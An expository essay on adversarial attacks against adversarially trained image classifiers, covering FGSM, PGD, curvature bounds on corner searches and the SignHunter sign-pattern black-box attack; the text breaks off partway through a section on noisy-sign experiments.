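# Searching over sign patterns to attack adversarially trained networks, and what it means for testing robustness

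## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and the question

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers study them mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and return one score per class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, put the photograph in a different class. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers make such examples against the network throughout training and train it to classify them correctly.

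Most attacks adjust each pixel continuously, in steps that follow the gradient of the network's error. A smaller group, sign-pattern searches, assigns a plus or a minus to each pixel or block of pixels and looks for the pattern that increases the error most. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) introduced a search of this kind, SignHunter, and reported strong results against adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training usually uses continuous attacks, so they asked what their results implied for it, but left the question open. The answer affects how far robustness figures based on gradient attacks should be trusted.

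### The perturbation box

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness 120, 60, 200 and 3 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the limit ε (epsilon) on the change to each pixel is 8. The attacker may set the first pixel anywhere from 112 to 128, the second from 52 to 68, the third from 192 to 208, and the fourth from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot go below zero. The permitted images form a four-dimensional box, the perturbation box, which papers usually call the l-infinity ball. This box contains 58,956 images with whole-number brightness values. A sign-pattern search looks only at the 16 corners, where every pixel has moved by plus or minus ε (or as far as the brightness scale allows).

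For real images, even the corners of the box are too numerous to list. The images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value is a separate dimension of the box, so the box has 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits.

The box is a crude approximation of "looks the same to a person". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that limits of this kind match real threats poorly. They still support using such limits because a precise limit makes a claim testable, and a network that fails inside the box will almost certainly also fail against attackers who face fewer restrictions.

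Inside the box, an attack is an optimisation problem. Write x for the image, y for its true class, θ for the network's weights and δ for the change. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and looks for

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Cross-entropy, one of two losses that recur in this literature, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. When that probability is very close to 1, the loss and its gradient both shrink towards zero, which leaves the attacker almost nothing to follow. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) shows this effect on a small CIFAR-10 network, where an attack succeeded on every image when its objective used the network's raw scores, but on only 88.62% when it used the probabilities that the softmax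 computes from those scores.

Margin loss skips the softmax and subtracts the true class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes. It is therefore positive exactly when the classifier errs. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner (2016). Their paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives and found that the best was three times as good as the worst, which was cross-entropy. That factor may not carry over to attacks inside a fixed box, because their attack looked for the smallest successful change and had to balance the size of the change against the loss.

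### Gradient signs, in one step or many

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Suppose the gradient at the four-pixel image is (0.9, −0.002, −0.3, 0.05). FGSM changes the pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8, which moves the image to a corner of the allowed region. The second pixel changes as much as the first, even though its gradient is negligible.

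For a linear model, discarding the sizes and keeping only the signs still gives the worst possible change. The output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so each value contributes separately, and the worst change moves each one by its limit, ε, in the direction of its weight's sign. With n weights of average magnitude m, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, changing four pixel values shifts the sum by about 0.001, while changing all 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image shifts it by nearly 1.

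Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε at a quarter of the brightness range made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images. The attack's success depended on its choice of signs. A network of the same kind trained on images with random plus-or-minus-ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, while training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

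Networks are not linear everywhere, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel outside the box to the nearest edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from a random point in the box and, for CIFAR-10, trained against seven steps of size 2 with ε at 8. They used the sign of the gradient because it made the step size easier to choose. A pixel will usually hit the edge and stay there if its gradient keeps the same sign, but if the sign flips from step to step, the pixel moves back and forth and may finish anywhere between the edges.

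Mądry and colleagues also wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in the box of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The developer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, and moves on to the next batch. If the loss at the true inner maximum were small for every image, no change in the box could fool the network. PGD only approximates that maximum, so the training directly protects against the changes PGD finds, and protection against the rest of the box should be checked.

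Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the approximation was good. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would not find, and a gradient-free search is an obvious way to look for them.

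### What the attacker sees, and how the attacker pays

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, which FGSM and PGD require. Each step takes one backward pass through the network (back-propagation), which yields all 3,072 entries of the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image at once.

Score-based attackers can only submit images and read off the scores or the loss, and they pay in queries. They can still estimate a slope by nudging the image a distance h in some direction v and computing

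( L(θ, x + h·v, y) − L(θ, x, y) ) / h.

Each comparison gives the slope in only one direction, so estimating a full gradient takes about as many queries as the image has pixels. For the network that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this would take 268,203 queries, but they allowed each attack only 10,000. So they looked only for the signs of the gradient's entries and ignored their sizes. This binary view began as a way to save queries and had nothing to do with adversarial training.

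With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. A small change to the input usually doesn't change that class, so the attacker has no losses to compare. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), instead takes a random walk along the border between the right class and a wrong one, which also requires many queries.

A transfer attack sends no queries to the target. The attacker computes gradients on another network and hopes that the resulting attack also works on the target. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that success depends heavily on how similar the two networks are. Surviving a transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

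### Why the strongest attack sets the figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 how much robust accuracy depends on the attack. Every row below describes the same adversarially trained network, with ε = 8.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy with ordinary training | Transfer | 86.0% |
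| PGD, 7 steps, on an independent copy with adversarial training | Transfer | 64.2% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD on the CW loss, 30 steps | White-box | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |

A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack may have missed one that exists. The accuracy measured under each attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network gets right everywhere in the box, and the lowest figure is the tightest bound. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that attacks give upper bounds on robustness while proofs give lower bounds, and that proofs are much harder to produce. Uesato and colleagues define "obscurity" as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack reached. Nobody can normally compute obscurity, because that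 would require knowing the true worst-case loss.

An image counts as robust only if every attack tried on it fails. So an attack that is weaker on average can still lower the measured robustness if it succeeds on a few images where the stronger attack failed.

The gap can be very large under gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead to them. One cause is a saturated softmax, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later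 fails.

PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that withstood the attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10, close to the original figure, and believed that it did not obfuscate gradients. They also listed symptoms of masking. One that is important for sign-pattern searches is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also compute gradients, so doing worse suggests that the gradients are misleading.

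### The question from 2019

In their list of open problems, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly observed that standard adversarial training relies on continuous methods such as PGD, while their own attack came from a binary view, and asked, "What are the implications?" They also asked whether looking at the corners of the box is enough to find adversarial examples. They published the work the following year as *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020), and its abstract still centres on the move from continuous to binary optimisation.

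The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because PGD takes the sign of the gradient at every step and FGSM reaches a corner of the ε-ball in one step. A PGD-trained network is therefore trained on sign-based perturbations throughout. SignHunter chooses its signs by comparing loss values at points a full ε away, whereas PGD uses the gradient at the current point and takes a small step. SignHunter also uses only the model's output scores and a limited number of queries. Any of these could explain a difference in results between the two attacks, and only some of them have to do with perturbations being binary.

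The 2019 question has three parts that need separate answers. One is whether some images have adversarial examples only away from the corners of the box. If many do, a search confined to corners will miss those examples no matter how many queries it makes.

Is searching the corners better than following gradients? Even if the best corner is as damaging as any point in the box, a search that tries a few thousand of the 2^3072 corners may never get close to it. A fair comparison has to use the same loss and ε for both methods, and decide how many queries to count as equal to one gradient computation.

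If the search beats a well-run white-box attack, the network shows the symptom of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues describe, and there is reason to suspect its gradients. Beating a transfer attack is not evidence of masking, because that attack uses gradients from a different network. Beating a short PGD run is not necessarily evidence either. On the network in the table, increasing PGD from seven steps to twenty lowered accuracy by more than four points without changing the search space.

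## When the strongest perturbation is a pattern of signs

A search confined to corners misses something only if the loss is higher somewhere else in the box than at every corner. With a linear loss that cannot happen, because each pixel contributes separately and counts most at one end of its range, as in the linear model behind FGSM. If g is the gradient, the loss can rise by at most

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|),

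at the corner sign(g), which is where FGSM goes. For the four-pixel gradient (0.9, −0.002, −0.3, 0.05) and ε = 8, the maximum rise is 8 × 1.252, or about 10. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, start from the same result for linear classifiers with two classes.

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, use this fact to justify an attack that tries only corners. Maximising a linear function under linear limits is a linear program, and a linear program on a bounded region always has a solution at an extreme point, which for the box is a corner. They interpret FGSM as solving one such program and PGD as solving a series of them, each with a new gradient.

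That argument applies only to the linear approximation at each step. The network's actual loss may curve between the current point and the corner, and so be lower at the corner than the gradient suggests. Extending the argument to networks requires a condition on this curvature.

### Moving one pixel at a time

A function of one variable is convex if its graph never rises above the line between any two of its points. On an interval, such a function is highest at one of the ends.

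Suppose the loss is convex in each pixel separately, with the other pixels held fixed. From any point in the box, moving the first pixel to whichever end of its range gives the higher loss cannot lower the loss. The same is true for each pixel after it. Once all n pixels have been moved, the image is at a corner, and its loss is at least as high as at the start. A search confined to corners can therefore still find the highest loss in the box. The argument still holds when the limits of the brightness scale shorten some sides of the box.

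This condition is weaker than ordinary convexity. The function δ₁δ₂ on the square from −1 to 1 is a saddle that rises along one diagonal and falls along the other, but it is linear in each coordinate. At the point (0.5, 0.2) it equals 0.1. Moving the first coordinate to 1 raises it to 0.2, and then moving the second coordinate to 1 raises it to 1.

Linear classifiers meet the condition with any number of classes, under both cross-entropy and margin loss. For neural networks, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use a formula that separates two sources of curvature. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's raw scores. If the scores changed linearly with the pixels, the loss would have the curvature matrix

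G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J,

where J holds the slopes of the scores and p the predicted probabilities. This matrix never gives negative curvature in any direction. Any downward bend in the loss must therefore come from the network's own bending.

In a network built from ReLU units, which compute relu(z) = max(z, 0), that bending happens only at creases, where a unit switches on or off. Between creases the scores are linear and the cross-entropy loss is convex, so an isolated peak inside the box must lie on a crease.

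### A peak that no corner reaches

Two units are enough to make one. Take a single pixel whose change d runs from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

L(d) = relu(d) − 2·relu(d − 0.5).

The loss is zero up to d = 0, climbs to 0.5 at d = 0.5, and falls back to zero at d = 1, so it is zero at both corners. If the classifier errs whenever the loss exceeds 0.25, every change between 0.25 and 0.75 fools it. A sign-pattern search could try both corners, find no error, and wrongly report that the image is safe.

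Trained networks can also behave this way. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) cites earlier work in which networks trained with FGSM had higher losses partway to FGSM's corner than at the corner itself.

### How much the corners can miss

The possible shortfall depends on how sharply the loss bends downward. The bound that follows is a derivation made here, not a published result. Suppose the loss inside the box is quadratic:

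L(δ) = L(0) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along pixel i changes as pixel j gets brighter.

Take any point d in the box and round it at random to a corner s. For each pixel, independently, set sᵢ to +ε with probability (1 + dᵢ/ε)/2 and to −ε otherwise. The average of sᵢ is then dᵢ, so on average the linear terms keep their value. Because the choices are independent, the average of sᵢsⱼ is dᵢdⱼ for any two different pixels, and those terms keep their value as well. Only the squares change, because sᵢ² is always ε². This gives

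average of L(s) = L(d) + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ(ε² − dᵢ²).

At least one corner does as well as the average or better, so

L(d) − L(best corner) ≤ ½ Σᵢ max(0, −Hᵢᵢ)(ε² − dᵢ²).

Leaving out the pixels with positive Hᵢᵢ can only loosen the bound. If no diagonal entry is negative, the right-hand side is zero, which agrees with the argument about moving one pixel at a time. The bound is tight, because for one pixel with L = −δ², the peak at zero is higher than both corners by ε², which is exactly what the formula gives.

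The entries Hᵢⱼ with i ≠ j, which describe interactions between different pixels, no longer appear. However strong those interactions are, only downward curvature along a pixel's own axis can create a peak higher than every corner.

Let m be the average size of the slopes and a the average of max(0, −Hᵢᵢ). On a linear loss, the attacker gains εm per pixel. The shortfall from searching only corners is at most ½ε²a per pixel, or a fraction εa/(2m) of that gain. Moving a pixel by ε changes its own slope by εa. If that change is a fifth of the average slope, corners lose at most a tenth of the linear gain.

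A real loss is not exactly quadratic, but if it stays within ρ of some quadratic everywhere in the box, the bound grows by at most 2ρ. Creases in the loss can make ρ large, because the slope changes abruptly at a crease.

### What adversarial training does to the curvature

How much a search over corners can miss on adversarially trained networks is therefore partly an empirical question. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) started with ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They fine-tuned the networks on adversarial examples for 20 and 10 epochs (passes over the training data) respectively, and compared the Hessian before and after at 100 random test images. For a ReLU network, the exact second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere, so they measured how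 much the gradient changed over a small, finite distance.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature along its main directions, shrank strongly after the fine-tuning. The rounding bound depends on the Hessian's negative diagonal entries, which cannot add up to more, in size, than its negative eigenvalues do. Flattening the loss therefore lowers the limit on how much a search over corners alone can miss.

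The effect also appeared in the attacks. With ε = 4, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy before fine-tuning was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so FGSM's single step to a corner had become almost as damaging as PGD's 20 small steps.

Robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones, even though Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. These findings are compatible because a linear loss is easy to attack only if its slopes are steep. Linearity makes the slope at the image a reliable guide to the loss in the rest of the box.

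Qin and colleagues measured that reliability directly. Their non-linearity measure γ is the largest gap, anywhere in the box, between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at the image predicts:

γ = max over δ in the box of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |.

They trained five CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different number of PGD steps. The last column gives accuracy under a strong attack that tries every wrong class in turn, with ε = 8.

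| PGD steps in training | Size of γ, roughly | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Networks trained against one- or two-step attacks learned to defeat them by making the loss non-linear near the inputs. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise identifies local non-linearity as the main reason FGSM training fails, and shows that a single convolutional filter can cause this non-linearity. So adversarial training produces a nearly linear loss only if the attack used in training is strong enough.

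Another short derivation made here uses γ to limit how much loss an attack can miss by checking only corners. The loss at the corner sign(g) is at least the linear prediction there minus γ. The loss anywhere in the box is at most the largest linear prediction plus γ, and the largest prediction occurs at that same corner. The loss at FGSM's corner is therefore within 2γ of the true maximum. For γ = 0.1 the gap is at most 0.2, so under cross-entropy no other point in the box can push the true class's probability below about 82% of its value at that corner. For γ = 10 the bound allows a gap of 20, which is too loose to be useful.

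The bound depends on a measured γ, and the true value may be higher because Qin and colleagues searched for the largest gap with 50 gradient steps. They also tracked it on training images. Even a difference of 0.2 is enough to change the class of an image near the decision boundary. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD lowered accuracy about ten points further than FGSM, so about a tenth of the test images needed a better perturbation than the corner FGSM produces, though another corner might have been enough for many of them.

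Standard adversarial training also leaves some curvature in the loss that a developer could remove. When Qin and colleagues strengthened their attack on CIFAR-10 networks, an adversarially trained network lost 5.64 points of accuracy, while one they had trained with an explicit penalty on γ lost 2.18. They suggest that standard adversarial training may involve some gradient masking.

### Why flatness helps both kinds of attack

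On a linear loss with gradient g, switching the perturbation of pixel i from −ε to +ε changes the loss by 2εgᵢ, regardless of the other pixels. A sign-pattern search could therefore choose each pixel's sign with one comparison and never revisit it. Gradient ascent is even simpler, since one backward pass gives all the signs.

On a quadratic loss, the same switch changes the loss by

2ε · ( gᵢ + Σ Hᵢⱼsⱼ ), summed over all j ≠ i.

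The best sign for a pixel now depends on the signs of the others. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ doesn't affect the choice, because sᵢ² is the same for either sign. However, negative diagonal entries can create a peak away from the corners, where a search over signs would miss it. The off-diagonal entries make the best corner hard to find.

Those interactions hinder gradient ascent in the same way, because the slope along pixel i contains the same sum and changes as the other pixels move. When adversarial training shrinks the Hessian, both attacks become easier. Flatness can explain why a sign-pattern search does well against an adversarially trained network with few queries, but not why it would do better than PGD.

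Evidence from a gradient-free attack fits this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples, which raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD (ε = 8) from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, the gradient-free attack, and 41.1% under 100-step PGD. SPSA does not search over signs, so the result supports only the general point that gradients are useful for finding attacks when the loss is flat.

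### Finding the best corner

Even if the corners contain the maximum, an attacker still has to find it. Moon and colleagues call the exact problem NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of pixels. They argue that trying every corner takes 2ⁿ queries for n pixels. The number of corners alone does not prove that the problem is NP-hard, since a linear loss has just as many and a single gradient finds the best one.

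A better reason comes from a problem about graphs called MaxCut. The task is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give every node a sign for its group. The number of crossing edges is then

¼ Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)², summed over all edges,

because each edge contributes 1 if its ends have different signs and 0 otherwise. This is a quadratic function of signs, and maximising it is NP-hard. It is also convex, so nothing inside the box beats the best corner. Allowing values between −1 and +1 neither raises the maximum nor makes the problem easier in general. The difficulty comes from the interactions, and it is there whether the attacker thinks in signs or in continuous changes.

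A square with four nodes shows how a search gets stuck. The best pattern alternates plus and minus around the square, so that all four edges join opposite signs. If the signs are instead plus, plus, minus, minus, only two edges do. Switching any one node gains one such edge and loses another, so a search that switches single nodes and accepts only improvements stops there. Gradient ascent stops there too, because the gradient pushes every node towards the end of its range where it already is.

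NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Good adversarial training produces nearly linear losses, which are far from those cases, and the MaxCut argument does not show that an attack on a trained network must fail.

Defenders meet the same quadratic from the other side, when they want a guarantee against every change in the box. For networks with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues limit the worst margin by asking how large the gradient could become anywhere in the box. This leads to the maximum of

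tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) u,

where W and v hold the network's weights, each entry of t lies between −1 and 1, and each entry of u, the slope of one hidden unit, lies between 0 and 1. The expression is linear in every entry separately, so its maximum also sits at a corner. They point out its similarity to MaxCut and borrow the standard way of approximating that problem. After rescaling u, they collect the variables in one vector y and replace the matrix yyᵀ with any matrix P that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

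Enlarging the set of allowed matrices can only raise the maximum, so the result is an upper bound. The bound is generally loose, partly because some combinations of slopes in u may not occur for any image in the box. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to keep the bound low. Its error on MNIST was 4.2% without an attack, and the bound guaranteed that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The guarantee covers interior points as well as corners. Later that year, their *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth.

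### Gradient attacks that aim at corners

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* that PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, while the textbook method steps along the gradient itself. The sign step is the best move on a linear loss if no pixel may change by more than the step size α, by the same corner argument applied to a smaller box around the current image.

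Chen and colleagues built their own attack on the Frank-Wolfe method from 1956, which works with corners of the full box. At each step the attack computes the gradient, picks the corner that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way there:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − wₜ)·xₜ + wₜ·( x + ε·sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

The weight wₜ lies between 0 and 1, so no step can leave the box and the attack needs no projection. With a single step of weight 1, the attack is FGSM. Their version also averages the gradient over past steps. The corners depend on the constraint. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) mostly limits the sum of all changes instead of the largest one. A corner of that region changes a single pixel value, and ten steps on a CIFAR-10 network changed fewer than three values on average.

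Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove that, in the box, the final perturbation is a weighted average of the corners the attack aimed at. The attack can therefore finish inside the box even though it aims only at corners. In the one-pixel example, the peak at d = 0.5 is three quarters of the corner +1 plus one quarter of the corner −1. The attack finishes at a corner only if the gradient's signs never change along the way, in which case FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step.

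The length of the perturbation shows how stable the signs are from step to step. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts divide it by the length the perturbation would have at a corner. If a tenth of the signs flip between two equally weighted steps, those pixels end at zero and the ratio is √0.9, or about 0.95. They ran 20 steps with ε = 8/255 against three CIFAR-10 architectures. The ratio was close to 1 on the networks with PGD adversarial training and clearly lower on the ordinary networks.

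On the robust networks, then, the gradient pointed to almost the same corner all along the path. The same measurement with PGD would be less informative. Moon and colleagues report that PGD's perturbations mostly end at corners, but Tsiligkaridis and Roberts point out that a large enough step size puts them there anyway.

Neither observation shows that the best corner is nearby. Chen and colleagues prove that, on a smooth loss, their attack approaches a point where, according to the gradient, moving toward any corner would bring no further gain. The split of the square where the search gets stuck is such a point, and its value is half the best possible. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so the proof is only a guide for them.

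### Steps that do not settle

A fixed step size can also keep a sign-based attack from reaching a peak. On the one-pixel loss above, PGD with steps of 0.3 starts at d = 0.1, moves to 0.4 and then to 0.7, past the peak. The slope there is negative, so it returns to 0.4 and keeps switching between those two points. The loss alternates between 0.4 and 0.3 and never reaches the peak value of 0.5.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains this by rewriting the sign step as an ordinary gradient step. Since sign(gᵢ) equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, pixel i effectively has the step size α/|gᵢ|, which grows without limit as gᵢ approaches zero. Near a smooth peak, where an optimiser should slow down, the sign step therefore keeps its full length. The paper's remedy forces every pixel's effective step size to fall over time.

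Their evidence comes mainly from transfer attacks. They ran I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, on one ImageNet network and tested the resulting images on another. The success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. Missing the peak may have little to do with this drop, because an attack can also fit the first network so closely that it stops working on others. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) also reports that repeating FGSM makes the white-box attack stronger but the transfer attack weaker.

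The white-box results support the second explanation. On the network that supplied the gradients, a common attack with momentum succeeded on 100.0% of images with or without decaying steps. When Tao and colleagues transferred the attack to other networks, decaying steps raised its success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3, an ordinary network, and from 40.7% to 41.1% on an adversarially trained one.

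Their convergence proof also assumes that the loss is concave throughout the box, meaning that it never bends upward there. They justify this by saying that the box is small and a successful attack raises the loss, but a loss that bends upward can also rise. Cross-entropy bends upward wherever the network is linear. If the loss is strictly concave, its peak can also lie inside the box, away from the corners.

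Cheng and colleagues instead object that the sign step points in a different direction from the gradient, about 49 degrees away for the four-pixel gradient. They rescale the gradient instead of taking its signs, and they too report gains mainly for transfer attacks. The angle matters if the total length of the step is limited. In the box, each pixel has its own limit, and on a linear loss the corner sign(g) still raises the loss the most.

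Still, a corner search can slightly outperform PGD when PGD oscillates. For example, if the loss is −(δ₁ + δ₂)² and the perturbation to each of two pixels can range from −1 to 1, the corner (+1, −1) reaches the maximum loss of zero. PGD with steps of 0.3, starting at (0.1, 0.1), alternates between that point and (−0.2, −0.2), so its best loss is −0.04. PGD falls short here because of its step size, and smaller steps would bring its loss as close to zero as the attacker likes. A fair comparison of the two kinds of attack therefore has to include a PGD run with small or shrinking steps.

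## SignHunter against three hardened image classifiers

SignHunter works from loss values alone. It flips the signs of a block of pixel values, checks the loss at the new corner, and keeps the flip unless the loss has fallen. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give each sign pattern s a score, the rise in loss per unit of ε:

D(s) = ( L(x + ε·s) − L(x) ) / ε.

Since L(x) and ε stay the same throughout, the pattern with the highest score is also the corner with the highest loss. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the score is

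D(s) = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ,

and each sign affects only its own term. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call this property separability, and their search relies on it.

### From all the signs to single signs

The first step flips every sign in the pattern. The next two steps flip the first half and then the second half, and the four after that flip one quarter each. The blocks keep shrinking until each contains a single value. Each flip requires one query. The blocks are runs of consecutive entries in the list of pixel values, so their boundaries do not depend on what the image shows.

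Suppose the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2) and the pattern starts as all plus.

| Query | Signs flipped | Pattern tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | − − − − | −2 | Keep |
| 2 | First half | + + − − | 2 | Keep |
| 3 | Second half | + + + + | 2 | Keep |
| 4 | First value | − + + + | −4 | Undo |
| 5 | Second value | + − + + | 4 | Keep |
| 6 | Third value | + − − + | 0 | Undo |
| 7 | Fourth value | + − + − | 8 | Keep |

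The final score is 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8, the highest any of the 16 patterns can reach. SignHunter never queries its starting pattern, so it has nothing to compare the first flip with and always keeps that flip. It also accepts ties, and the third query here restores the starting pattern.

The large blocks gained nothing in this example because the gradient changes sign inside each half. With the gradient (3, 1, −2, −2), the second query would have reached the best score. Large blocks save queries when neighbouring gradient entries share a sign, or when a few large entries dominate a block.

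Many earlier score-based attacks queried in random directions. SignHunter instead chooses each query based on the results of previous ones, according to *Fast and efficient black-box testing for AI cybersecurity*, a summary from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which supported the work.

### The guarantee and its assumption

If n is a power of two, a full pass takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + n = 2n − 1 queries. In the last round, SignHunter flips each sign individually, and a flip raises a linear loss only if the old sign was wrong. By the end of the round, every sign therefore matches the gradient's, and the image is at the corner FGSM would have chosen. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly conclude that SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM after about 2n queries, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for the ImageNet network they attacked.

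The proof assumes that the score approximates the slope of the loss at the original image in the direction s, or at least ranks the patterns in the same order. Finite differences normally use a tiny step to make this true. SignHunter uses a step of ε, which goes all the way to the corner, so the proof assumes that the loss is close to linear across the whole box. When signs interact, a pass can end at a corner with a much lower score than the best one. On the four-node square from the MaxCut example, starting from all plus, the same seven flips end at a pattern with two crossing edges, while the best pattern has four.

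The guarantee alone is a poor reason to use SignHunter. If the loss is linear, estimating the gradient one entry at a time takes n + 1 queries, about half as many as SignHunter's full pass, and gives each entry's size as well as its sign. The case for SignHunter therefore depends on how well it performs long before it finishes a pass.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had hoped that the binary view would bring a larger saving in theory. If all n gradient entries had the same size m, a pattern with d wrong signs would score m·(n − 2d), so every query would tell the attacker how many signs were wrong. Finding the pattern would then resemble a game of Mastermind. Any method that always solves this game needs at least n / log₂(n + 1) queries, or about 265 for a CIFAR-10 image, though actual methods may need more.

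Unequal gradient entries make the right signs harder to find, because one wrong sign on a large entry looks like several wrong signs on small ones. In a toy test with 80 signs, a published search strategy found the right pattern after 22 queries when all entries had the same size. With two different sizes, it used 51 queries and stopped with four signs wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also built a search with a proven limit on its error, but it considered all 2ⁿ patterns and was too slow for images. They chose SignHunter because it worked best in practice.

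### How many signs an attack needs

The researchers tested how well an attack works when only some of the signs are correct, using a "noisy" FGSM adapted from an experiment by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry. They computed the true gradient, kept some of its signs and chose the others at random. In one version they kept the signs for the pixel values with the largest slopes, and in another they kept a random selection. They used 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and counted only those that the network classified correctly without an attack.

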